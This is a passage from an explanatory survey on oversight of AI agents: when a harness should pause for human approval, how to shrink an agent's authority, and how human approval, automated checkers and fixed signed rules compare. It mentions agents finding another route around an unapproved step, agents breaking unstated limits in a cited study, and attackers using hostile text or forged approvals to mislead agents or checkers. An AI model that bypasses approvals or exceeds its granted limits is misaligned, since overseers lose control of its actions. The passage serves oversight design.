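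Across 864 simulated cases, their scheduling method had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask. It assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it accounts for waiting but not fatigue. It also deals with requests for missing information, not permission. An agent may look up an order number instead of asking for it, but it must not look for another way to send a message that the clerk hasn't approved yet. The pause therefore has to prevent the outcome, whichever tool the agent might use. After the clerk answers, the harness should also check the held message again in case a dispute started during the wait.

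The harness can reduce what the agent may do instead of pausing. Shajari's trading agent can drop from trading freely to trading within lower limits, then to needing approval for each trade, and finally to only making recommendations. The invoice agent could write its emails as drafts for the clerk to send. Nobody has to approve a reduction, although it can leave work half finished.

For the remaining changes, the harness should request a person's approval immediately. At step 3, it could request permission for the agent to send up to twelve messages, without attachments, to suppliers on file. Stopping all work while the clerk decides makes sense if the rest of the task depends on the answer, or if there are signs that hostile text has taken control of the agent.

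### People, checkers and fixed rules

Researchers and companies disagree most about who should make these decisions, because a person may have information that no checker or rule uses and still overlook an obvious danger.

Wang and colleagues at UCLA argue for human approval because only users know what they meant. They respond to the objection that people can't keep up by proposing to ask better questions, and to ask them earlier. Before the task begins, when the clerk is already thinking about it, a model could look for ambiguities in the request and draft rules for the clerk to correct. They cite a system that predicted users' permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy, which they consider good enough for a draft but not for a final decision.

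The argument for automated checkers is that human attention is limited. Anthropic's checker blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers refused, and it did no worse late in a session. Better-designed approval prompts might narrow that gap, but nobody has shown this over a full working day. Supporters of human approval reply that an attacker who can mislead the agent might also mislead a second model, and that the commands in that test were dangerous regardless of what the user wanted.

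Wei and Xiong use fixed rules to enforce the policy, rather than trusting the agent or another model to interpret it. In their design, a grant carries a signature, so an email claiming that the clerk has approved something has no effect. A refusal also identifies the exact condition that failed, while a checking model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict. But someone has to write the rules, and Wang and colleagues point out that formal policy languages are too difficult for most users, and that one system for generating rules automatically found only 71% of the necessary ones. Fixed rules also can't enforce a limit that nobody has stated, and most of the limits that agents broke in the study by Yang and colleagues were unstated.

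Despite their differences, these positions all leave some decisions to a person while trying to limit how often that person is asked. Wei and Xiong require a person's approval for anything irreversible and treat excessive prompts as a security weakness. Anthropic's checker runs after fixed deny rules and hands over to a person after repeated blocks. Wang and colleagues want models to filter out the clearly safe and clearly dangerous requests.

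ToolFence lets a reviewing model grant an agent more authority during a task, while Trident lets only the user amend that authority. Zhang and Zhang offer a compromise in which a person sets a ceiling on the agent's authority at the start and the agent begins below it. Evidence such as passed tests or a good record can then raise its authority up to the ceiling. They warn that if the agent can produce this evidence itself, only the ceiling protects against an attacker.

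In the invoice task, the clerk could set the ceiling at twelve emails to suppliers on file, and a checker could turn on email after confirming that an order number is missing. The clerk would then get no approval request at step 3, but would have to decide whether to allow email before knowing if the agent needed it. Zhang and Zhang concede that the ceiling is still hard to choose, because a high one gives little protection and a low one interrupts useful work.
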